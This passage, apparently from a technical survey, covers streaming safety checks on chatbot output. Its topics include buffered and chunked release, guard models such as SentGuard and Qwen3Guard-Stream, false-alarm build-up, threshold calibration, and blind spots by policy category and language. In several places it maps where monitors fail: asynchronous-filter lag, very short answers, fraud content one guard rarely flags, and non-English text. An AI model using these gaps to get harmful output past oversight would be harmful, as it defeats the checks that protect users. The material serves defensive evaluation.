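A buffer also lets the program rewrite the text instead of stopping. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team tested this with CARE, a system that discards recent text when a check flags it and has the model try again. They used a 40-token buffer and allowed up to five retries. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users would have waited for 70 extra tokens on average, or about 1.75 seconds at 40 tokens per second. Ordinary users would probably wait less, since most of their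 requests wouldn't trigger a rewrite.

### Releasing checked chunks

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service hold streamed text briefly by default and release it in chunks. The user waits for the model to write the first chunk and for the check to pass it. If a later chunk fails, the answer ends there and the earlier chunks stay on the screen.

Chunk size determines much of the user's experience. For agents built on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, or about eight to ten English words. A developer can choose a longer interval to reduce the number of checks. An interval counted in characters can split a word. In AWS's example, a three-character interval splits "Hello" into "Hel" and "lo".

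NeMo Guardrails uses much larger chunks. The default in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* is 200 tokens, which would take five seconds to generate at 40 tokens per second. If a developer kept that size but chose to check text before displaying it, the program would hold a 160-token answer until it was complete, and the user would gain nothing from streaming.

Smaller chunks reach the user sooner but give the check less new text to read. NeMo Guardrails carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next to give the check some context. This helps when a sentence crosses the boundary, but not when a passage's purpose is clear only from its opening paragraph, 300 tokens earlier.

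Users may also find chunked text unpleasant to watch. AI SDK's developer help page, *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, describes the text from Azure as slow and arriving "in big chunks". Some users have reported fixing this, according to the page, by switching Azure to its asynchronous filter. The text then flows smoothly because Azure no longer waits for the check before sending it. A developer who makes this switch to improve the display also changes how much harmful text a user might see.

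### Showing text at once and checking behind it

With an asynchronous filter, the user doesn't wait for the check, and how much harmful text gets through depends on how far the check lags behind. Microsoft says Azure's asynchronous filter may issue warnings in increments of up to about 1,000 characters. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 250 tokens, or a long paragraph.

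When Microsoft (2023) introduced this option, it warned that users might receive harmful content that the default filter would have caught immediately. Customers had to apply for approval and have a suitable use, such as summarization or writing code. According to Microsoft's newer documentation, all customers can now switch the option on themselves.

In NeMo Guardrails, a developer who enables streaming and changes nothing else will show users each 200-token chunk unchecked at first. Streaming is off by default, but NVIDIA lists `stream_first`, which sends text to users before checking it, as on by default.

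| Product | Default | What the developer can switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Checks chunks, then shows them | Shows text, then checks it |
| Azure OpenAI | Checks chunks, then shows them | Shows text, then checks it |
| NeMo Guardrails | Holds the whole response | Shows text, then checks it, unless the developer also turns off `stream_first` |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Holds the whole response | Checks the prompt, then shows the response immediately |

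Users may see different things after a late stop, depending on the app. When a check blocks a chunk, NVIDIA's software sends the developer's program an error message such as "Blocked by self check output rails". The program can leave the unfinished answer on the screen, add an explanation, or delete the whole answer, as DeepSeek's app did with its account of Tiananmen Square.

Whether an app deletes a flagged passage or only stops writing matters because people read more slowly than models write. Suppose a model writes a 200-token passage in five seconds and a check flags it immediately afterward. A person reading four words per second would have read about 20 of its roughly 150 words. If the app deletes the passage, the user has probably missed most of it, but if the app only stops writing, the user can still read all of it. A program that receives the text through an API gets all of it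 immediately, so deleting it from a screen offers no protection.

### SentGuard's one-sentence buffer

SentGuard (Yu and colleagues, June 2026) checks each chunk of a response before the user sees it, but lets the chatbot keep writing during the check. A program collects the chatbot's tokens in a hidden buffer until a punctuation mark ends the chunk. SentGuard then classifies the user's query together with the response up to that point, while the chatbot writes the next chunk into the buffer. If the verdict is "safe", the program displays the checked chunk. Otherwise, it can stop the answer or replace the rest.

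The chunks are often shorter than sentences, because the program splits text at commas as well as at periods, question marks and exclamation marks. In the team's tests, responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, or ten tokens per chunk. The splitter has no special rules for decimal numbers, web addresses or computer code, so it would cut "3.5" in two. It could also hold back a long list with no punctuation until the end.

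Letting the model write during the check saves time. If the chatbot paused for each of the 16 checks, the answer would take 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. With the buffer, the chatbot needs 250 milliseconds to write the next ten tokens at 40 tokens per second, so each check finishes well before the next chunk is ready. Only the final check adds to the total, because there is nothing left to write. The extra time is

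(*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *c*/*v*) + *D*

where *M* is the number of chunks, *D* is the time per check, *c* is the number of tokens per chunk and *v* is the chatbot's speed in tokens per second. Up to 160 tokens per second, the delay stays at 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the chatbot writes chunks slightly faster than SentGuard can check them, and the delay rises to about a tenth of a second.

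Yu and colleagues calculated these delays from average chunk lengths and replayed responses, not from a live service. A very short chunk, such as "However,", might cause a brief pause on a fast system. The calculation measures when the answer ends, so it gives the same 36-millisecond delay for a check of the complete response. A user watching the screen would care more that the first words appear after about 0.3 seconds with SentGuard, instead of four with a complete-response check.

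#### Training on partial answers

SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team trained it on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 examples, of which 8,900 are full conversations and the rest are partial ones. Some conversations come from the existing Aegis 2.0 dataset. For others, the team generated potentially harmful queries and collected both safe and unsafe answers, so that SentGuard couldn't rely on the query alone.

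For each unsafe response, the dataset marks the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. Suppose a response has 12 chunks and the harm starts in chunk 5. StreamSafe turns it into six training examples:

- The first four chunks, and a shorter opening of one to three chunks, both labeled safe.
- The first five, six and seven chunks, and the full response, all labeled unsafe.

Most examples therefore come from around the point where the answer changes. A safe response gives only two examples, an early part and the full text.

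Training on partial conversations as well as full ones raised the share of unsafe responses that SentGuard flagged within two chunks from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a public set of responses. Both versions ran on the same schedule of checks at punctuation marks, so the gain came from the training data. Model size had little effect. On StreamSafe's own test, versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters both flagged about 90% within two chunks, so an operator might be able to use a small guard.

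### How soon do checks flag harmful answers?

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two "sentences", which in practice are its short chunks. Yu and colleagues compared it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-level check. The table shows the share of unsafe responses each had flagged by the second and sixth chunks.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Stream, by chunk 2 | SentGuard, by chunk 2 | Qwen3Guard-Stream, by chunk 6 | SentGuard, by chunk 6 |
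|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 83.5% | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.0% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 100% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 88.7% | 67.3% | 94.4% |
| StreamSafe | 36.9% | 89.8% | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| Average | 69.6% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |

SentGuard was faster than Qwen3Guard-Stream on every set, including the four that SentGuard's developers didn't create. The gap was widest on StreamSafe by the second chunk and on WildGuardTest by the sixth, when Qwen3Guard-Stream had still missed about a third of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest. Among the WildGuardTest responses it did catch, its first flag came in chunk 13 on average, compared with chunk 2.6 for SentGuard.

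In SentGuard's results, "uncertain" verdicts count as unsafe, which favors early flags. On average, SentGuard still wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream, so it was not flagging everything.

But these figures measure delay from the start of the response rather than the start of the harm. SentGuard flagged 83.5% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest after a single chunk of about ten tokens, which rarely contains much harmful information. It can also read the user's query, so it was probably often reacting to a dangerous request and an opening that agreed to help. In practice, that is close to the prediction that Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to make, even though StreamSafe's labels are meant to mark harm that has already appeared. Qwen's labeling method is designed to exclude such predictions, which may explain part of Qwen3Guard-Stream's delay.

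In the Qwen team's own timing test, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the human-marked sentence in about 86% of 813 responses. Flagging an earlier sentence earns no credit in this test, but it does in Yu and colleagues' test.

The Qwen team also tested 569 responses that included the chatbot's reasoning before its answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected about 66.8% of these within 128 tokens, or a little over three seconds at 40 tokens per second. The team attributes the greater difficulty to the informal, unstructured way models write their reasoning. If a product displays the reasoning, users see more harmful text before a late flag, but if it hides the reasoning, a flag there can still come before they see any.

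#### Are sentences better than tokens?

Yu and colleagues' comparison can't establish their claim that sentences are the best compromise between speed and context, because the two checks differ in their training data as well as in how often they run. One result suggests that how often they run isn't the explanation. When the team ran Qwen3Guard-Gen, which Qwen trained on full responses, after every chunk, it flagged an average of 77.9% of unsafe responses within two chunks, compared with 69.6% for the token-level version. It also had about twice the rate of false alarms.

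For a closer comparison, Wei and colleagues retrained both SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on the training data for each of five datasets. They then calculated F1, counting a response as flagged if the check flagged any part of it. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored higher on all five, by 0.5 to 9.8 points. On the two datasets with the largest gaps, both checks ran every ten tokens, although SentGuard normally runs at punctuation marks. On the other three, where each check used its own schedule, the gaps were 0.5, 1.3 and 2.7 points.

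The two studies are compatible because F1 doesn't measure how early a flag comes. SentGuard may flag harmful answers sooner while making more mistakes overall after retraining. Together, the studies give an operator little reason to choose a check just because it works on sentences. The stronger practical argument for checking by sentence is that it keeps the number of checks manageable and ends a stopped answer at a punctuation mark.

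### The cost of rereading

A guard that needs the earlier text for context may have to read it again at every check. If a program resubmits a growing response every 32 tokens, as in the Qwen team's speed comparison, the first 31 checks of a 1,000-token response cover

32 × (1 + 2 + … + 31) = 32 × 496 = 15,872 tokens

and the final check reads all 1,000, for a total of 16,872. The total grows roughly with the square of the response's length, so a response twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Larger chunks reduce it:

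| New tokens per check | Checks | Tokens read for a 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50,500 |
| 32 | 32 | 16,872 |
| 200 | 5 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The guard usually needs the user's prompt as well. A 500-token prompt would add 16,000 tokens if the program checked the response every 32 tokens.

An operator can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the guard's calculations for text that hasn't changed. The guard then processes each token of the response only once, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. If a guard writes its verdict, its template may place instructions after the response. The guard has to reprocess those instructions at every check because the text before them has changed. Putting them before the response lets the guard reuse more of its stored calculations.

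Another solution is to send the guard only recent text. With 200 new tokens and 50 old ones per check, it would read about 1,200 tokens for a 1,000-token response. This takes little compute even if the guard stores nothing between checks, but the guard can no longer use most of the earlier answer.

Stopping a response early also reduces the number of tokens the chatbot generates. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped unsafe responses after reading 4.7% of their tokens on average, which saved about 451 tokens per stopped response. But the operator has to run checks on every response and saves tokens only on those it stops. If one response in 200 is harmful, the saving averages a little over two tokens per response across all responses.

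## Why do false alarms add up over a long response?

A check that runs at every token has hundreds of chances to stop a harmless response by mistake, and one mistake is enough. Suppose the check wrongly flags each harmless token with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, so that a mistake at one token makes a mistake at another no more likely. The chance of passing one token without a false alarm is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing all *T* tokens is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The share of harmless responses that the check stops is therefore

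1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If *p* is 0.001%, or one mistake in 100,000 tokens, the check stops about 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses. If *p* is 0.1%, it stops about 63% of them, even though it judges 99.9% of harmless tokens correctly.

| Tokens in the response | *p* = 0.001% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.1%, two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
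| 300 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 3.9% | 33% | 98% | 0.4% |

When the share of harmless responses stopped is small, it is close to *T* × *p*, so a response twice as long is about twice as likely to trigger a false alarm. To stop only 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token responses, the check can raise just one false alarm per million tokens.

The last column applies a rule like Qwen3Guard-Stream's, which acts only on two flags in a row. The chance of mistakenly flagging both tokens in a neighboring pair is *p*², or one in a million, and a 1,000-token response has 999 such pairs. Waiting for a second flag would cut the chance of a false alarm from 63% to 0.1%, but only if the mistakes are independent.

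### Why mistakes come in runs

At token 41, a check reads the same prompt and 40 tokens that it read at token 40, plus one new token. If something in that text, such as a discussion of overdoses, caused a false alarm at token 40, it will probably cause another at token 41.

Suppose a check reads 1,000 harmless responses of 1,000 tokens each and wrongly flags 0.1% of the tokens, or 1,000 in total. The number of responses it stops depends on where those flags fall:

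| Where the 1,000 false flags fall | Stopped by a single flag | Stopped by two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 632 | 1 |
| In runs of 50, each in a different response | 20 | 20 |
| On every token of one response | 1 | 1 |

When mistakes come in runs, the formula greatly overstates the build-up, and the two-flag rule helps much less because it filters out isolated mistakes but not a run of 50. An operator therefore can't use a check's per-token error rate alone to work out how many users it will interrupt.

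*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a token-level guard whose false alarms often began with the user's question. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. If false alarms were equally likely at every token, about 1% of those in a 300-token response would fall there. At the first token, the average score was already 0.59 for responses the guard later flagged wrongly, compared with 0.24 for those it didn't. Since almost none of the answer existed yet, the guard must have been reacting mainly to the prompt. A longer answer adds little to the risk of this kind of false alarm, and waiting for a second flag is unlikely to prevent it.

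The guard's false alarms came from its training data. About 98% of the unsafe responses in the first training set were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by classifying the question alone. Lenin and colleagues first tried relabeling about 19,000 borderline responses as safe, which halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points. They then trained a copy of the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and averaged its weights with the original's. False alarms on six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912, and recall rose.

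### How much do false alarms build up in practice?

*TRACE*, which introduces a detector of the same name that reads a chatbot's hidden states, gives a rough measure of how false alarms add up by comparing those that detectors raise on finished responses with those they raise when any token can trigger a flag. On harmless responses that Qwen3-8B wrote for the WildGuard data, the detector Kelp had a false-positive rate of 2.6% on finished responses and 7.5% when any token could trigger a flag.

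If each of 300 tokens had carried an independent 2.6% risk of a false alarm, Kelp would have flagged more than 99.9% of the responses. The actual increase is what three independent checks would produce. Across three chatbots and two datasets, the share of responses flagged at any token was always higher than the share flagged when finished, but never by more than three independent checks would produce.

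This comparison probably understates the build-up for some other detectors. Li and colleagues trained Kelp to score the first tokens of every response as harmless, which discourages early false alarms. The *TRACE* team also used its own version of Kelp, whose results sometimes differ from the original's. The increase was larger for the 7-billion-parameter classifier that the Streaming Content Monitor's developers trained only on complete responses. Its false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 36.8%, about what six or seven independent checks would produce.

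The *TRACE* detector includes the accumulation in its training. It gives each token *i* a risk *q*<sub>*i*</sub> and combines the risks up to token *t* into

*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1 − (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *q*<sub>*t*</sub>)

This is the earlier formula with a different probability at each token. Training penalizes the detector if the total at the end of a harmless response is high, so the detector has to keep its token scores low enough that they don't add up to a false alarm. In all six settings, its any-token false-positive rate was within one percentage point of its rate for finished responses.

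On S-Eval, the other dataset, both detectors still raised most of their false alarms in the longest fifth of the harmless responses. These responses may also have covered more sensitive material, so length may not be the only reason.

### Do token-level checks raise more false alarms than sentence-level ones?

Yu and colleagues' results don't show that judging single tokens leads to "frequent false positives", although they give this as one reason for checking sentences. The table gives each guard's streaming false-positive rate, using the 8-billion-parameter versions of both Qwen guards. SentGuard's figure for StreamSafe is calculated from its reported average of 7.41%.

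| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13.98% | 10.79% | 7.92% |
| SafeRLHF | 20.20% | 15.34% | 15.20% |
| XSTest | 5.16% | 3.80% | 4.62% |
| WildGuardTest | 7.93% | 4.00% | 4.49% |
| StreamSafe | 45.39% | 12.59% | 4.8% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-level guard, raised fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Gen on all five sets. It roughly matched SentGuard on SafeRLHF, XSTest and WildGuardTest, but SentGuard did clearly better on BeaverTails and on StreamSafe, which SentGuard's developers built.

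But Yu and colleagues called every guard after each punctuated chunk rather than after each token, so a typical response of 160 tokens got 16 verdicts instead of 160. They don't report how they combined Qwen3Guard-Stream's verdicts within a chunk, or whether its "controversial" label counted as unsafe. If they used only the verdict at the end of each chunk, a false flag earlier in the chunk would not have counted.

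The table therefore compares differently trained guards run on the same checking schedule. It is evidence that a guard trained for streaming handles partial answers better than one trained on finished responses. It cannot show whether checking every token causes more false alarms than checking every sentence.

WildGuard, another guard trained on finished responses, raised far more false alarms when it checked responses repeatedly. On complete StreamSafe responses, it had an F1 of 95.4. The test set has 683 harmless and 517 harmful responses, so that score allows at most 49 false alarms, or about 7% of the harmless responses. When WildGuard read the same kind of response chunk by chunk, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones. StreamSafe includes the chatbot's reasoning before its answer, and a model may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it. A guard that has read only the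 discussion may not be able to predict the refusal.

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream at every token in their tests on four sets of harmless requests. The smallest version averaged 28.4% wrongful refusals, compared with 17.1% for a Qwen3Guard-Gen model of the same size, which read the prompt and the finished response once. The token-level guard did worse on all four sets, which fits Yu and colleagues' claim better than their own experiment does. The two models also differ in training, so the number of checks may not explain the whole gap. Model size made a bigger difference, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 11.4%.

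### What happens when harm is rare

Even if a check rarely interrupts harmless responses, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose 10 in a million exchanges are harmful, and a check has 95% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate. Out of a million exchanges, it catches 9 or 10 of the harmful ones and also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

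precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The same check looks very different when harm is more common:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% | 78 |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 250 | 99.9% | 97 |

The last row resembles a balanced benchmark, where half the responses are harmful. The check's F1 of 97 would look excellent there, but in the first row 98% of its flags are wrong. Improving recall would barely help in that row, since perfect recall would add only half a correct flag per million exchanges. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

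Public test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. In the six that Lenin and colleagues used, 17% to 57% of responses are unsafe. Their finished guard had the highest average F1 (83.6) of the open guards they compared, but it wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless responses. On ordinary traffic, that rate would mean about 143,000 false alarms per million exchanges. The real number would probably be much lower, because the harmless responses in these tests often deal with sensitive subjects and most everyday requests don't. An operator therefore can't predict the number of false alarms from either the F1 or the benchmark's false-positive rate.

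Most test sets are also too small to measure the rates that matter in deployment. XSTest-Resp has about 370 harmless responses, so one false alarm is a rate of 0.27%. Even if a check raised no false alarms on them, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

### Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic

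An operator can avoid the formula by measuring whole responses. It runs the check on a large sample of ordinary chats and records each response's highest score, after any smoothing. To stop 0.1% of responses, it sets the threshold so that 0.1% of these peak scores exceed it, or ten in a sample of 10,000. The peak scores already reflect the length of the responses and any runs of mistakes, so the operator doesn't have to assume that mistakes are independent.

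Cunningham and colleagues used a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. That rate includes correct refusals, but if harm is rare enough, nearly all of the refusals are false alarms.

The sample size limits how precisely the threshold can be set. If 10 of 10,000 chats exceed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 of 100,000, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

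Real traffic may also differ from the sample. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, both set to 0.1% on WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The rates were lower in that case, but they can also be higher. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity checks for AI agents. The threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Zero false alarms in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so chance can't explain the second model's 36%. The stricter threshold also caught only 1 of 19 harmful cases for one model, while the original setting caught 11.

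A threshold is only useful if the scores take enough different values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that writes out its reasons before its verdict and reports that 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. When the threshold had to keep false positives at 1%, the guard retained only about a tenth of its recall. Such a guard has usually reached an answer by the time it finishes reasoning, so there are few intermediate scores to separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

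*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with language models that were asked to score emails. The models gave only 10 or 11 different scores. If many harmless emails share a score, an operator has to flag all of them or none.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Statistical methods can set a threshold that limits false alarms over a whole response, as measured by the streaming false-positive rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*.

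One of the methods, conformal risk control, adds a small correction to the procedure of counting false alarms in a sample. If *k* of *n* harmless calibration responses cross a threshold, the operator may use that threshold for a target rate ε only if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 counts the next, unseen response as a possible false alarm. With a target of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 allows nine false alarms instead of ten. The operator needs at least 999 harmless responses to use the method, because with fewer the left side exceeds 0.1% even when *k* is zero.

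The guarantee holds on average over many calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can still give too loose a threshold. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) applied a conformal method to generated video with a target false-alarm rate of 1% and only 112 calibration streams. In one setting, 3.5% of new harmless streams crossed the threshold. The rule above allows no false alarms in a calibration sample that small, so the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring stream. About one sample in 20 would give a true false-alarm rate above 2.6%.

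Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which keeps the true rate below the target for all but a chosen fraction of calibration samples. For a 0.1% target and 95% confidence, this version needs about 3,000 harmless responses for calibration, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. It also sets a more cautious threshold, which usually lets more harm through.

#### Sequential tests

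Another approach treats the scores as evidence that accumulates. At each step, a sequential test computes a ratio:

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = probability of the scores so far if the response is harmful / probability of the same scores if it is harmless

If a harmful response is twice as likely as a harmless one to produce the scores seen so far, the ratio is 2. For harmless responses, the ratio averages 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the response is. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of harmless responses, the test would wait until the ratio reached 1,000. This limit holds even when mistakes come in runs, as long as the probabilities account for the whole sequence of scores.

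In practice, the operator has to estimate those probabilities from examples, and errors in the estimates can break the guarantee. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments on mathematical reasoning, an alarm meant that a solution looked wrong. One version of the test exceeded its 5% and 10% limits for one of the two models.

The experiments on harmful content used the Streaming Content Monitor's scores on FineHarm and Llama Guard's scores on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. All the methods kept false alarms within their targets. The single thresholds caught harmful responses earlier than the sequential tests did. They also caught the most harmful responses on FineHarm, but one of the sequential tests caught the most on the conversations. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method, since recall was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below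 80% on the conversations.

These experiments are far from deployment conditions. Schirmer and colleagues list targets of 5% to 50% for one set of mathematical tests, while Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1%. The conformal guarantees also assume that calibration and live responses come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when users make new kinds of requests or the operator changes the chatbot.

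Even with a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate, most flags can be wrong when malicious emails are rare. Bista and colleagues used conformal calibration to cut the false-positive rate of Claude Sonnet 4 as an email classifier from 4.0% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 200 of every 10,000 emails were malicious, false alarms would drop from 392 to 78 and correct flags from about 188 to 175, so nearly a third of the remaining flags would still be wrong. If only 2 in 10,000 were malicious, the calibrated classifier would raise about 80 false alarms and fewer than two correct flags.

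## What do output checks catch, and what do they miss?

Output checks catch most harmful responses in public tests but miss many. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) tested nine guard models on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful responses. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode caught the most, 81%, and Llama Guard 3-8B caught the fewest, 62%.

The share of harmful responses that a guard misses depends heavily on the kind of harm. HaloGuard 2.0, the token-level guard from Lenin and colleagues, missed 6% of the harmful responses in XSTest-Resp and 30% in WildGuardTest. Its F1 was highest, at 96.4, on HarmBench, whose prompts ask openly for something harmful. These figures are probably optimistic because the team built part of the training data from an analysis of the guard's errors on the same test sets, though it excluded the test responses themselves.

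Lenin and colleagues found that an earlier version of HaloGuard sometimes missed subtle harm in everyday areas such as property crime, privacy and drugs, as well as harm in very short responses. A check that waits for a long run of high scores can't flag a harmful answer of two or three tokens, however high those tokens score. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore acts on a single token that scores at least 0.975, or on two in a row that score at least 0.70. Its multilingual version needs three in a row, so it can't flag a response of one or two tokens. Few test sets contain such short answers, so a guard's average F1 hardly changes if it misses them all.

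Some of the errors recorded against a guard are mistakes in the test. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors, both misses and false alarms, and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy. About two-thirds were real mistakes by the guard. The team made these judgments under its own policy, so reviewers with a different policy might have blamed the guard more often.

### Harm that the policy names

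A guard detects the kinds of content that its policy and training data cover. The clearest example is the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*'s Chinese test of politically sensitive content, which has 4,038 responses, half of them harmful. The table compares this test with a Chinese translation of XSTest-Resp.

| Response F1 in Chinese | Political test | XSTest-Resp |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 17.7 | 83.2 |
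| Llama Guard 4-12B | 22.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 28.0 | 87.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 90.4 | 88.2 |

Llama Guard 4 can judge Chinese text, since it scores 82.1 on the second test. But it scores 22.9 on the political test, where a check that flagged everything would score 66.7, so it let most of the harmful responses through. It caught only about 13% to 15% of them, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones.

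The Qwen team wrote both the policy and the test, and it has not published the test. The scores therefore show that Qwen3Guard learned Qwen's definition of harmful political content, but not that the other guards are bad at recognizing political falsehoods under their own definitions. Even the Qwen guard's score depends on how strict a setting the operator chooses. The 8-billion-parameter streaming version scores 90.9 in strict mode but 70.5 in loose mode.

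Guards from American developers also differ in how many responses they flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions whose answers are on Wikipedia, then ran three guards on the responses. They used ShieldGemma with four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. The table shows the share of responses that each guard flagged.

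| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3-8B | ShieldGemma-2B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Explosives | 25.0% | 33.8% | 24.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged only one fraud response in 500, while the other two guards flagged about one in six. None of its four policies names fraud. It flagged more weapons responses than the others did, and its overall rate is between theirs, so an operator who looked only at the total would not notice the gap on fraud. These rates don't measure recall, because many of the responses were refusals or harmless answers and nobody labeled them all by hand. But ShieldGemma probably missed some harmful fraud responses, given how many more the other guards flagged.

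Including a category in a safety policy doesn't guarantee good detection. Qwen's policy covers copyright violation, but Qwen3Guard-Gen had more trouble identifying it than the other categories. The Qwen team attributes this to the category's rarity.

### Other languages

Guards often perform worse outside English. One test, PolyGuardPrompts, contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, so the differences between languages don't come from different subject matter. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for responses, with the Qwen guards in strict mode:

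| Guard | English | Arabic | Japanese | Average of eight less common languages in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5 | 44.4 | 68.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 66.4 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 78.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 76.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 75.7 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 76.1 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

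WildGuard loses 30 points between English and Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B loses about one. Among the smallest Qwen guards, the streaming version loses 7.3 points between English and the last column, compared with 2.9 for the version that reads whole responses. The difference is much smaller at 8 billion parameters, and at 4 billion the streaming version loses slightly less. An operator who wants a small streaming guard should therefore test it in every language its users write in.

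A lower F1 can mean more misses or more false alarms. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, reports that several guards flag too little harmful text in languages other than English. Most of what they do flag is harmful, so their precision is high but their recall is low. On two multilingual sets of responses, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of about 96% and 97% but a recall of only 57% and 64%. Language doesn't fully explain the misses, since the same guard caught just 62% of the harmful responses in the English WildGuardTest.

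The usual explanation is the training data. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the prompt guard that preceded HaloGuard 2.0, a guard may be able to reason in a language and still fail because its training never required it to separate safe from unsafe text in that language. Results from *IndicGuard* (2026) fit this explanation. Its guard was trained on examples in English and ten Indian languages, and its average F1 on responses was 88.4 in the Indian languages and 89.4 in English.

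HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version averaged 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, five points above the best Qwen guard. But Lenin and colleagues trained the model on a companion dataset to that benchmark and then used its failures on the benchmark to correct it, so its lead may be smaller on other tests.

Repeating the same conversations in every language makes the scores easy to compare, but it leaves out harm that has no English original. A guard could do well on PolyGuardPrompts and still miss a local slur or a scam that works only in one country.

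### Reasoning traces

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test guards on this text, the Qwen team gave questions from BeaverTails, a public test set, to reasoning models and had people label the output. The table compares the guards' F1 scores on that output with their scores on the ordinary BeaverTails responses.

| Guard | Ordinary responses | Reasoning and answers |
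|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, strict | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 84.4 | 71.4 |
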